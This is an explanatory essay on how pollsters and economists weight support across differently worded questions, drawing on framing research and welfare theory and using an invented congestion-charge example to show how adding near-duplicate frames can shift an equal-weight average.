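# Weighting Schemes for Averaging Preferences Across Frames, and the Problem of Duplicated Frames

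## Asking one question under several frames

A cross-frame average measures public support for a policy. A pollster describes the policy in several ways, records how many people back it under each description, and combines the results into one figure. The measure responds to an old difficulty in survey research, which is that people often back a policy under one description and reject it under another. But someone has to decide how much each description counts, and has to decide again whenever a new description closely resembles one already in use. Economists and voting theorists have worked on problems of the same form for decades, mostly with candidates or possible states of the world instead of descriptions.

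A frame is a way of describing a choice that can change people's answers even though the options stay the same, and a framing effect is that change. The political scientist James Druckman complained that scholars use these words loosely. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001), he separated frames in communication, which are the words and emphasis a speaker chooses, from frames in thought, which are what a person considers relevant to a situation. Averaging deals with frames in communication, because a pollster controls the wording of a question but doesn't directly control what the respondent thinks.

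### Equivalent wordings and different emphases

Some framing effects arise between wordings that are logically equivalent, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Druckman calls these equivalency framing effects. The best-known case comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble and 22% chose the certain programme, 50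 points fewer than in the first group, although the outcomes were the same.

In an emphasis framing effect, by contrast, the speaker draws attention to one of several relevant considerations, and people give it more weight when they form an opinion. Opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether a speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Americans tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it means higher taxes. Both statements about the spending can be true, but they don't mean the same thing.

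Druckman separates the two because of a condition called preference invariance, which requires that preferences not depend on arbitrary features of how someone elicits them. Equivalency effects violate this condition, because a person who likes the 95% programme and dislikes the 5% programme has judged the same programme differently without any new reason to do so. Emphasis effects do not violate it, because someone who turns against the rally after thinking about public safety has changed their mind for a reason.

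Two wordings may also describe two different policies, in which case the gap between the answers is not a framing effect. It can be hard to tell whether they do. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, between 20 and 25% of respondents in the mid-1980s said the country spent too little on "welfare", while 63 to 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Druckman doubts that wordings of this kind are equivalent, since poor people include many who receive no welfare. The political scientist Larry Bartels, in *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (2003), argued instead that both phrases refer to the same programmes and that looking for a substantive difference is pointless. Druckman seems right about what the words mean, and Bartels about what the government would be funding. A pollster who means to average the two results needs to decide which of those matters,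 because otherwise the average may combine support for one policy with support for another.

### A poll from March 2026

A recent American poll shows that support can differ widely between wordings, and that rewording a question can easily change the policy it describes. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) surveyed 1,035 adults on immigration, transgender rights and federal spending. Each respondent answered one or two versions of a question on the same broad policy, with unrelated items in between so that people would not notice the pairing. An "amnesty" program granting legal status to people who had entered the country illegally was favoured by 45% and opposed by 47%, while a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants was favoured by 76% and opposed by 18%.

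Morris describes this as a 60-point swing, which is the change in margin from 2 points against to 58 points in favour. Support, the quantity averaged across frames, rose by 31 points.

Morris also attributes the swing entirely to question wording, which is too strong. The citizenship version covered only taxpayers who had been in the country for at least ten years and had passed a background check. The amnesty version set no such conditions. Someone can reject legal status for everyone who crossed the border illegally but accept citizenship for long-settled taxpayers with clean records without contradicting themselves.

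A 2013 experiment by the Public Religion Research Institute gives a rough idea of how much conditions can matter. *Republicans and Evangelicals Support a Path to Citizenships With Basic Requirements* reports the results for 2,018 people, randomly divided into three groups and all asked about a "path to citizenship". Support was 59% when the question mentioned no conditions, 68% when it referred to "certain requirements", and 71% when it listed back taxes, learning English and a background check. Conditions alone therefore added 12 points overall, and 23 points among Republicans, from 39% to 62%. Some of Morris's 31 points probably reflect a different policy rather than a different frame, but subtracting 12 from 31 would not isolate the framing effect, because the polls are thirteen years apart and their conditions differ.

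The same caution applies to the poll's most striking numbers. By Morris's count, 64% of adults gave contradictory answers on transgender rights and 51% did so on immigration. On transgender rights, a majority opposed "gender-affirming care for minors", while a plurality supported the right of parents to pursue treatment that a doctor recommends for a child with gender dysphoria. A person could give both answers consistently by thinking the treatment unwise but still wanting the family to decide. The two percentages are therefore better read as the share of people whose answers align with opposite political camps than as the share who hold beliefs that cannot both be true. The design is still useful because Morris's paired questions can show whether the same person answers both ways. Most wording experiments can't show this because they compare separate groups. If people had noticed the pairing,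 they would presumably have tried to be consistent, which would have lowered the counts.

### Whether one wording gives the true answer

Pollsters need to average across frames only if no single frame reveals the public's real opinion. Bartels argues that none does, because citizens have attitudes but not preferences. A preference, in his sense, is a definite view that a person holds before being asked, complete and consistent enough that any reasonable question would bring it out. Attitudes are real, and he does not think they are irrational, but people have many of them, and any given question brings out only some.

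Bartels's argument starts with an experiment that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. They asked half of a national sample whether the United States should let communist reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and 36% said yes. They first asked the other half whether a communist country such as Russia should let American reporters in. Ninety percent said it should, and 73% then said yes to the communist reporters. Bartels suspects that most observers would prefer the 73% figure, because those respondents had taken into account one more relevant consideration, reciprocity. By that reasoning, a question that raised a further consideration ought to be better still. Nobody can raise every relevant consideration, and Bartels sees no evident way to say which selection is best.

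That reasoning depends on the second group having had more to think about. In Bartels's next case, neither wording gives people more to consider than the other. In three experiments in the 1970s, between 44 and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, while only about half as many would "forbid" it. Bartels says he can suggest no sensible way to decide which figure represents the true opinion.

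Bartels does not accept that this is only a problem for pollsters. In 1997 the city of Houston held a referendum on its affirmative action programmes. Polls suggested that voters would agree to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment". The city council instead asked whether they wished to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, and 55% voted no. According to the newspaper report that Bartels quotes, the legal effect was the same under either wording. Houston never held a vote on the other wording, so its result is an informed guess.

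Being unable to tell which wording reveals the true opinion does not prove that there isn't one, since it might exist and be hard to measure. Bartels draws on psychology to fill this gap in the argument. He thinks attitudes are intrinsically dependent on context, so better questions would not remove the dependence. Either way, someone who has to report a single number faces much the same practical problem, because no wording is known to be the right one.

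Druckman objects that most of the evidence comes from artificial conditions. In an experiment reported in his 2001 article, students answered the disease problem with either neutral or party labels on the programmes. With the neutral labels, "Program A" and "Program B", 68% chose the certain programme in the version about saving lives and 24% in the version about deaths, a framing effect of 44 points. When the certain programme carried the name of the respondent's own party and the gamble that of the opposing party, the figures were 74% and 59%, an effect of 15 points. With the party labels swapped, they were 29% and 18%, an effect of 11 points. The party labels themselves changed many answers, but Druckman does not regard them as arbitrary, since they can carry relevant information. *Political Preference Formation* (Druckman 2004) extends the case to competition and discussion. In politics,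 people seldom hear only one frame, because the other side replies and friends disagree, and exposure to competing frames shrinks the effect.

Later work mostly supports him on the size of the effect. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects in the more realistic studies where frames competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames by falling back on their existing party attachments, whichever side the frame favoured. But competition does not always give the two sides equal influence. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) found that when people have even a slight interest in looking for information, the side that frames an issue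 first gains an advantage about as large as the one it would gain by repeating its message over time.

So Bartels probably overstates how unstable opinion is on issues that parties have fought over for years. But his problem remains, because a poll question or ballot paper uses one wording that somebody chose, and even a small framing effect can reverse a close result.

### Combining the answers

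A pollster could try to avoid this by presenting every frame to every respondent and then asking once. This is reasonable, and it brings some of the competition Druckman describes into the interview, but the pollster still has to choose which frames to include and which comes first. Averaging instead starts from separate answers. Stanford Public Pulse, a project that reviews American opinion research, holds that single poll questions cannot adequately capture opinion on immigration, and recommends comparing surveys and alternative ways of asking. Averaging also combines the answers. Its appeal is that no single wording decides the result, which limits the influence of whoever writes any one question.

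The average needs three ingredients. The frame set is the list of frames under which the pollster asks the question. Support in a frame, written s_f for frame f, is the share of respondents who back the policy when asked under that frame. Each frame also has a weight, w_f, which is zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The cross-frame average is then

A = Σ w_f × s_f

where the sum runs over every frame in the set. In words: multiply the support in each frame by the frame's weight, and add up the products.

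The denominator of s_f has to include everyone surveyed, but some published polls report percentages of a smaller group. Stanford Public Pulse describes a survey in which 64% favoured eventual citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but the question went only to people who had already said that they should be allowed to stay legally. As a share of all adults, support was roughly 36 to 38% across separate surveys. Entering 64 in the formula would overstate support under that frame by more than 25 points.

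In the disease problem, the weights can decide which programme wins. Let w be the weight on the frame about saving lives and 1 − w the weight on the frame about deaths. Average support for the certain programme is 72w + 22(1 − w), or 22 + 50w, which exceeds 50% only when w is above 0.56. With equal weights the certain programme loses, at 47%. Averaging removes the need to pick one frame as the true one, but Bartels's demand for a reason to favour one frame over another now applies to the weights.

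An invented example will make the weighting schemes easier to compare. A city is considering a congestion charge, which drivers would pay to enter the centre at busy times, and a parking levy, a yearly charge on workplace parking spaces. Pollsters describe each measure in three ways. The cost frame stresses what drivers or employers would pay, the clean-air frame stresses lower pollution, and the traffic frame stresses shorter journeys. The details of each measure are the same in every frame, so these are emphasis frames. A separate random group answers under each frame, and sampling error is ignored.

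| Invented data: support in each frame (%) | Cost frame | Clean-air frame | Traffic frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 38 | 62 | 56 |
| Parking levy | 45 | 50 | 49 |

The numbers are made up, but in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber report a similar pattern. They had 898 Americans choose between otherwise identical products, one of which included a surcharge for carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a tax instead of an offset changed the choices of Republicans and Independents but not those of Democrats. In the invented city, support for the congestion charge varies by 24 points across the frames, and support for the levy by only 5. The charge is ahead in the clean-air and traffic frames and behind in the cost frame, so the choice of weights can change which measure ranks higher.

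## What justifies a weighted average, and what the weights mean

A pollster could avoid weights by ranking one option above another only when it ranks higher in every frame. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule of this kind in 2009 for judging what makes a person better off when their choices are inconsistent. As Bernheim restated it in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), option x is unambiguously superior to option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5, depending on the frame. Bernheim concludes that owning the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to this person, without choosing a figure in between. According to his earlier article *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009), the rule is appealing because it works directly from choices and needs no unverifiable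 assumptions about the objectives behind them.

In the invented city, the rule gives no verdict, because the congestion charge beats the parking levy in two frames and loses to it in the third. Large leads in the first two frames can't make up for the loss in the third. Adding frames can't help either, because a new frame may add another disagreement, although an exact duplicate won't, since it always agrees with its original. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and Individual Welfare*, complain that such a rule reaches a conclusion only in very limited circumstances. A council that has to pick one of the two measures needs a more decisive rule.

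### From unanimity to a weighted sum

Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, work out what to add to the unanimity rule to get an average. They imagine a planner who wants what is best for one person but sees that person choose differently under different frames. They assume the person should follow some complete and consistent ranking of the options. They also assume that the person chooses consistently within any single frame, so that framing explains every inconsistency. Finally, they assume that the person's choices match that ranking in some frame, which they call the normative frame. The planner may not know which frame this is.

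The unanimity rule follows directly. If the person prefers the charge to the levy in every frame, they prefer it in the normative frame, whichever that is. But this holds only if the normative frame is on the planner's list, and a pollster's list may well omit it. The cost, clean-air and traffic frames each stress one consideration, while a sensible candidate for the normative frame would mention all three. If that frame is missing, agreement across the other three would not show that the person prefers the charge in the normative frame.

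The planner also has to rank options on which the frames disagree. Naik and Reck require this ranking to be complete and consistent, to respect unanimity, and to be continuous, which means that a tiny change in an option cannot cause a jump in its place. They assume too that there is some good, such as money, that the person always wants more of. Write u_f(x) for the person's utility from option x as judged in frame f, that is, a number that is higher the better x suits the preferences they show in that frame. Naik and Reck's Proposition 1 is that the planner's valuation must then take the form

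V(x) = W(u_1(x), u_2(x), …, u_m(x))

where W never falls when one of the utilities rises. Nothing about an option can count except how well it does in each frame.

The proof adapts an argument by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Suppose two policies give the person the same utility in every frame, but the planner strictly prefers policy A, perhaps because of who proposed it. If we add a small sum of money to policy B, the person prefers the improved B to A in every frame, so by unanimity the planner must rank it at least as high as A. But by continuity, a small enough sum cannot overturn a strict preference for A. The planner therefore cannot strictly prefer A to the original B.

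Proposition 1 is compatible with averaging the utilities, but also with taking the lowest one. It does not determine how the planner should trade a gain in one frame against a loss in another, which is what the city has to decide.

To get an average, Naik and Reck give the planner a set of weights on the frames and add a condition called independence. Suppose the planner thinks the charge would do the person more good if the clean-air frame were certainly the right one than if the cost frame were. Now mix the same 30% chance that the traffic frame is right into both situations. Independence requires the planner's order to stay as it was. With this condition and a slightly stronger form of unanimity, Proposition 2 gives

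V(x) = Σ w_f × u_f(x)

which is the cross-frame average with utility in place of support. The result is the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with frames in place of uncertain states of the world.

Proposition 2 specifies how a planner should use weights, but not which weights to use. Planners also don't have to accept independence. A planner who has no idea what the weights should be may prefer to hedge, and Naik and Reck's Proposition 3 shows that a weaker condition that permits hedging leads to a worst-case rule instead.

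### Probabilities or ethical judgements

Naik and Reck offer one interpretation in which w_f is the probability that frame f is the normative one, given what the planner knows, so a person can reason about what the weights should be. If support can stand in for utility, which is doubtful for reasons given below, the charge wins in the invented city whenever the cost frame's weight is below 50%, and the levy wins whenever it is above about 63%. Between those figures, the result depends on how the other two frames share the remaining weight. Someone who thinks the cost frame probably isn't the normative one should therefore choose the charge, and doesn't need exact weights to do so.

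The probability reading also implies that a duplicate frame should share the original's weight. Suppose the pollster rewords the cost frame and every policy gets the same support as before. The two versions are not rival hypotheses, because if the original reveals the right ranking, so does the copy. Writing another question about cost is also no evidence that cost is the right thing to think about. So if the cost frame had a probability of 30%, the two versions should have 30% between them. How they divide it makes no difference to the average, because both shares multiply the same support figures.

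The one exception is a frame that is built on quite different considerations but happens to produce the same support figures. Such a frame is a candidate that was missing from the pollster's list, so it should get its own probability, taken from all the other frames and not only from the one whose figures it matches.

Naik and Reck treat duplicates in much the same way in an appendix to their paper. They describe each frame by a set of preference parameters, such as how impatient the person is, and leave out of the basic list any "trivial" frame, meaning one whose parameters are a mixture of other frames' parameters. An exact duplicate is the simplest case, because its mixture contains only one frame, but other frames can drop out too. In the city, mixing one part cost frame with three parts clean-air frame gives 56% support for the charge and 48.75% for the levy, almost exactly the traffic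 frame's 56% and 49%. The pollster could delete the traffic frame, give a quarter of its weight to the cost frame and the rest to the clean-air frame, and hardly change either average. This is only an analogy, since Naik and Reck mix preference parameters, not support figures, and need utility to be linear in those parameters. Still, it shows that a weighted sum doesn't depend on how many frames there are, provided the weight of any deleted frame moves to the right remaining ones.

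Naik and Reck also allow the weights to be ethical judgements about how much each view of the person's welfare should count. They compare these with the weights that economists put on different people's gains when judging a policy for a society. But they note that the usual requirement of equal treatment, known as anonymity, is not useful for frames in general, because there is no objective population of frames to apply it to. They find it natural for the successive selves of one person, one for each period of life. It has a basis there because the number of periods is definite, whereas a pollster can always write another wording of a question. The comparison therefore gives less support than it seems to for counting duplicated frames in full, as we would count two people with identical tastes.

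On the ethical reading, the weight a copy should get depends on what the judgement is about. If it concerns views of welfare, a copy adds no new view and should share the original's weight. If the pollster thinks each wording should count separately, say because a different group of residents uses it, the copy may deserve more.

Researchers have tried to infer weights from experts' choices, from what people say they would pay to be nudged, and from the policies governments adopt. Naik and Reck point out that all these methods depend on normative judgements that no data can test. Using experts' choices, for example, means assuming that framing does not affect experts and that their underlying preferences match everyone else's. Transport economists may well give steadier answers about a congestion charge than other people, but they may also care less about the cost of driving to work.

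### If no frame is the right one

The probability reading requires exactly one frame to be right, and Bernheim doubts that any is. He thinks people have no existing overall ranking that good questions could reveal. For example, he might be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a professional success, worried about a family conflict and irritated by a mosquito bite, all at once, without any overall sense of how well his life is going. He weighs these things against each other only when he has to choose or answer a question about his well-being, and the weights he uses may vary with the circumstances. He calls "true preferences" a fiction. His view is close to Bartels's claim that citizens have attitudes but not preferences.

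Naik and Reck reply that the criticism applies to theories in which the planner knows the normative frame, whereas their planner does not know it and perhaps never could. This seems to answer a different objection. A normative frame could exist even if the planner could never identify it, but Bernheim thinks there probably isn't one. If he is right, each frame has a zero probability of being normative, so the weights can't add up to one. Proposition 2 is then unjustified, because it treats the frames as possible states of which exactly one is true. Proposition 1 still holds, since it needs only consistent choices within each frame and a planner who respects unanimity.

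Chambers and Hayashi take no position on whether a true preference exists, so a sceptic who still wants an average can use their approach. In their model, an economist sees only how often a person picks each option in each situation, meaning a menu of options together with a frame. The economist needs a rule that turns any such data into a ranking. The main requirement, called Combination, resembles a rule for pooling evidence. If a person's weekday choices and weekend choices each support x over y, the combined data must too.

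Chambers and Hayashi add two technical conditions and prove that the ranking must come from a weighted sum of choice shares. So far, how often the person picks bananas could still affect the ranking of apples and oranges. Further axioms prevent this, chiefly one that makes the ranking of two options depend only on how often the person chooses each of them. The score of an option is then

score(x) = Σ a_x(θ) × p(x | θ)

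where p(x | θ) is the share of times the person chooses x in situation θ, a_x(θ) is a positive weight, and the sum covers every situation in which x is available. This is closer to a poll average than Naik and Reck's formula, because it adds up shares and not utilities. But again the weights come from outside. Chambers and Hayashi call them a "prior view" of how important it is that someone chose x in that situation.

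These weights may also differ between options in the same situation, which a cross-frame average does not allow. For example, Chambers and Hayashi suggest that choosing the last item on a list might count for more because people tend to overlook it. By the same reasoning, backing the charge after hearing about its cost might count for more than backing it after hearing about clean air. A pollster who wants one weight per frame must also require that the policies be treated alike.

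The theorem does not settle how to treat duplicate frames. Because it uses shares, asking a question ten times under one frame gives that frame no extra influence, but a reworded copy of the frame counts as a new situation with its own weight. Chambers and Hayashi propose a correction for options that appear in more situations than others. A copy of the cost frame covers the charge and the levy equally, so the correction would not remove the cost frame's extra influence. Chambers and Hayashi's axioms, like Naik and Reck's, apply to a fixed list of frames and place no condition on what should happen when the list grows.

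### Comparing utilities across frames

Proposition 2 adds utilities from different frames, which makes sense only if they are on a common scale. Suppose that under the clean-air frame a resident would pay £30 to have the charge instead of the levy, and under the cost frame £10 to have the levy instead of the charge. With equal weights, the charge is ahead by £10 on average. But the cost frame might make money feel more important. If a pound matters more than three times as much to the resident's welfare when judged in that frame, the levy ranks higher. Tripling the scale of utility in one frame has the same effect on the ranking as tripling its weight relative to the others, so a weight of one half has no definite meaning until someone sets the scales.

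Naik and Reck explore using money as the common measure. This works only if there is some starting situation in which the person is equally well off in every frame, and from which any given sum of money adds the same amount to utility in every frame. They find this condition plausible in some models but not in others. It seems unlikely to hold for a frame that stresses cost. They do not claim to have solved the problem, and argue that economists face the same one when they compare one person's gain with another's loss.

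Support percentages seem to avoid this problem, since 1% of respondents is the same number of people in every frame. If each weight is the probability that its frame is right, and the same frame is right for everyone, the cross-frame average is the share of people one should expect to back the policy in the right frame.

The percentages don't show how much people care or how they rank the two measures. A resident who mildly favours the charge counts as much as one whose child has asthma. In the clean-air frame, 62% back the charge and 50% back the levy, but everyone who backs the levy might also back the charge and like the levy better. Half the city would then prefer the levy, and only 12% would prefer the charge.

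An average of percentages can also hide the chance that a majority supports a policy. If the cost frame has a weight of 60% and the traffic frame 40%, the levy leads on average, 46.6% to 45.2%. Yet the charge has a 40% chance of majority support in the right frame, and the levy has none. A council that can act only with majority support might reasonably prefer the charge. A council that dislikes uncertainty might prefer the levy even under weights that put the charge ahead, because support for the levy varies so little between frames. Naik and Reck allow for this caution by lowering a policy's score when welfare differs widely between frames.

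### Counting only consistent answers

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid weights by measuring preferences only among people whose answer does not depend on the frame. With two frames, this is possible even when each person answers only once, provided the researcher assigns people to frames at random and assumes that the frame moves answers in only one direction. Suppose 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Then the 40% who opted in would have agreed either way, the 35% who opted out would have refused either way, and the remaining 25% follow the frame. Of the consistent 75%, 53% (40/75) prefer to share their data.

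Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company's pension plan. Enrolment was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them automatically. That makes 63.2% of employees consistent, and 77.7% of those prefer to be in the plan. An equally weighted average of the two enrolment rates is only 67.5%, because it counts every inconsistent employee as half a yes and half a no, which pulls the result towards 50%. Goldin and Reck note that splitting a referendum evenly between two wordings would have the same effect, and could change the outcome if the measure needed more than a simple majority. The effect is smaller in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where, on the same assumptions, 44% of consistent respondents prefer the certain programme and the equally weighted average is 47%.

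An advantage of this approach is that duplicating a frame does not change the result. Suppose that in the city, moving from the cost frame to the traffic frame to the clean-air frame only turns opponents of a measure into supporters. The consistent supporters are then the people who back it even in the cost frame, and the consistent opponents are those who reject it even in the clean-air frame. The traffic frame does not affect who is in either group, and neither would a copy of any of the three frames. In this example, 38% of residents consistently support the charge and 38% consistently oppose it, while 45% consistently support the levy and 50% consistently oppose it.

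But these results describe different groups, 76% of residents for the charge and 95% for the levy, so they don't strictly show which measure has more support. The method also leaves out people whose answers change with the frame, and they may want something different. At the pension company, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, after adjusting for age, race and sex. Among consistent employees, the higher earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. For the whole workforce, the basic assumptions imply only that between 49.1% and 85.9% prefer to be in the plan. Goldin and Reck narrow this to about 75% by assuming that consistent and inconsistent employees with the same pay, age, race and sex want the same things, and to about 69% with a model in which employees ignore the default only when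 enough is at stake. Someone who thinks inconsistent people have no real preference can use the 77.7% found among consistent employees, but a measure of public support with the same gap would leave out more than a third of the public.

Consistency does not guarantee a sound choice either, since a person can make the same mistake in every frame. The assumption that a frame moves everyone the same way is also more plausible for pension defaults than for political arguments. An argument about clean air may persuade one resident to back the charge but irritate another who would have backed it for a shorter commute. Without that assumption, the percentages can be badly misleading. Suppose 40% of people back a policy under one frame, a different 40% back it under another, and the remaining 20% never do. Any weighted average of the two frames gives 40% support. But under Goldin and Reck's results,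 everyone who backed the policy in either frame could really prefer it, which would put its true support at 80%.

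## Equal weights and what one duplicate does to them

The simplest scheme gives each of m frames a weight of 1/m. In the invented city, with its three frames, average support is (38 + 62 + 56)/3 = 52% for the congestion charge and (45 + 50 + 49)/3 = 48% for the parking levy. The charge ranks first and has a majority.

One argument for equal weights is that if a pollster has no reason to think one frame is a better guide than the others, giving it more weight would be arbitrary. Equal weights also limit the pollster's discretion. Someone free to choose any weights could make the charge win or lose at will, but equal weights leave nothing to adjust once the list of frames is fixed. The result is also easy to check, because a critic with the three support figures can recompute the average without accepting any theory about which frame is right.

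Other fixed formulas, such as always taking the middle figure, also limit discretion and are easy to audit. Only the appeal to ignorance explains why the weights should be equal.

### From ignorance to equal probabilities

Under the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace, we should treat mutually exclusive events as equally probable if we have no reason to think any of them more likely than another. Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives the principle from two standard axioms. One requires a consistent ranking of the options, and the other is the independence condition that Naik and Reck also use.

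Sinn introduces the idea with a trick devised by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and wins $100 if the next ball drawn has that colour. People will usually pay less to play this game than to play with an urn they know to be half black and half white. Raiffa then asks whether they care which colour they bet on. If they don't, he lets a coin choose for them, and they typically say the game is worth the same to them as before. But with the coin, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. To be consistent, they should have valued the unknown urn as highly as the half-and-half one.

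Sinn's proof extends this to any number of possibilities. Suppose that exactly one of the city's three frames is right and the pollster has no idea which. Support for the charge is 38% in the cost frame, 62% in the clean-air frame and 56% in the traffic frame. Now imagine two more policies, one with 56%, 38% and 62% support in those frames and the other with 62%, 56% and 38%. Preferring one of the three policies to another would mean treating some frame as more likely to be right, so the pollster must be indifferent between them. By independence, the pollster must also be indifferent between the charge and a lottery that picks one of the three policies with equal chances. Whichever frame is right, that lottery gives a one-in-three chance each of 38%, 62% and 56%. The pollster should therefore value the charge as if each frame had a known probability of one third.

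As with Naik and Reck's average, someone who likes to hedge can reject independence, because the lottery has an expected support of 52% in every frame, while the charge itself may turn out to have only 38%. The proof also requires complete ignorance, so it doesn't apply to a pollster who even slightly suspects that the cost frame misleads people. It also doesn't apply if no frame is right, as Bernheim suspects, or if the weights are ethical judgements. The pollster would then have to defend equal treatment of frames in some other way.

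### How to divide the cases

Even someone who accepts Sinn's axioms has to decide what counts as one case. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls this the most influential objection to the rule of assigning equal probabilities, and cites examples Joseph Bertrand gave in 1889 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. His own example has two options and two possible states. Option 1 is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option 2 is worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, option 1 has the higher expected value, 5 to 4. If we split the second state into two states with the same outcomes, the options themselves don't change, but each of the three states now gets a probability of one third, and option 2 has the higher expected value, 5 to 4.

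The economist Ken Binmore considers this a decisive objection to the rule. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule for deciding under ignorance is sensitive to such splits, but he accepts that this does not solve the problem.

We can sometimes find the right division by looking at how the possibilities arise. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert divided two tosses of a coin into three cases: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. If each case gets 1/3, heads on the first toss has a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Sinn avoids this mistake by drawing a tree. The first toss gives two branches with a probability of 1/2 each, and only the tails branch divides again, so the cases get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. He shows that his axioms support this method for any tree in which nothing favours one branch of a fork over another. The branches at each fork get equal shares of its probability,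 however many smaller branches they later divide into.

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage is harder. Someone draws two balls from an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. If the three possible contents are equally likely, the probability of a mixed pair is 1/3. If the four orders in which the balls can come out (white-white, black-black, white-black and black-white) are equally likely, it is 1/2. Sinn suggests that a person with no reason to prefer either way of counting should give each a weight of 1/2, which makes the probability 5/12. That is consistent with his method, but a third way of counting could change the figure again, so the answer still depends on which ways of counting someone has thought of.

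A list of frames is more like Savage's urn than d'Alembert's coin, because the pollster has nothing like a first toss from which to work out how the frames branch.

### Adding versions of the cost frame

Suppose an opponent of the charge persuades the pollster to add a fourth frame describing each measure as "a new tax on commuters". This nearly duplicates the cost frame, and support is about the same as under that frame, at 36% for the charge and 44% for the levy. The opponent later proposes another version, "one more bill for getting to work", under which support is 37% and 45%.

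| Frames in the set, equally weighted | Combined weight of the cost wordings | Congestion charge (%) | Parking levy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, clean air, traffic | 33% | 52 | 48 |
| The same, plus "a new tax on commuters" | 50% | 48 | 47 |
| The same, plus "one more bill for getting to work" | 60% | 45.8 | 46.6 |

The charge loses its majority after the first addition and falls behind the levy after the second. No resident has changed their mind, and the new questions add almost no information beyond what was already in the cost frame. The results changed because the cost argument now has 60% of the weight instead of a third. The new figures are slightly worse for the charge than the originals, but two exact duplicates of the cost frame would also put the levy ahead, by 46.8% to 46.4%.

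The size of the effect follows from a short formula. Start with m frames under which average support is A, and add k copies under which support is s. The old frames contribute mA to the total and the copies contribute ks, so the new average is

(mA + ks) / (m + k)

As k grows, this approaches s, because the copies outweigh the other frames. For a single copy in the city, it gives (3 × 52 + 36)/4 = 48.

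We can also work out how many copies it takes to push a policy below a threshold t, such as 50%. Suppose A is above t and s is below it. The new average falls below t when mA + ks is less than t(m + k), which we can rearrange as

k > m(A − t) / (t − s)

For the charge, the right-hand side is 3 × (52 − 50)/(50 − 36), or about 0.43, so one copy is enough. The same reasoning applies to the gap between two policies. The charge starts 4 points ahead of the levy on average but is 8 points behind under each new wording. The levy overtakes it when k exceeds 3 × 4/8 = 1.5, which takes two copies.

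A longer list gives some protection. With 30 frames and the same average of 52%, it would take five copies at 36% to remove the charge's majority. But the number of copies needed rises only in proportion to the length of the list. In this example, it is always just over a seventh of the number of original frames, and writing another version of a question takes little effort. A large lead protects better, since a policy that averaged 60% under three frames would lose its majority only after three copies at 36%.

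Exact duplicates cannot raise an option's average support above the highest support it gets in any single frame. The levy gets at most 50% in every original frame, so no number of duplicates could give it a majority.

Within that limit, though, whoever writes the list can get as close as they like to any set of weights by repeating frames in the right proportions. For example, equal weights on three cost wordings, one clean-air wording and one traffic wording amount to roughly the same thing as weights of 60% on cost, 20% on clean air and 20% on traffic. So the argument that equal weights limit discretion holds only if somebody else controls the list.

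Supporters of the charge could respond by adding two exact duplicates of the clean-air frame to the five frames in the table, which would bring the charge back to 50.4% and the levy to 47.6%. The result would then depend on which side kept writing questions for longer. A conscientious pollster could also produce the same imbalance by accident while trying to cover every way people talk about cost.

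### Whether people discount the copies themselves

The pollster might instead ask a panel of residents to set the weights, hoping they would notice that two cost frames make much the same point and give each frame less weight. Research on decision analysis suggests the residents would not reduce the weights enough.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight attributes, the features on which they would compare options. The researchers divided the same three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, although the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options.

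Other researchers have found this splitting bias too. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed the experiments and report that all of them found different weights for split and unsplit objectives. Warnings don't reliably prevent the bias. The review lists Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, among the studies that found it even after instructions to avoid it. Hämäläinen and Alaja worked with local residents and students on a real case, the regulation of a lake and river system.

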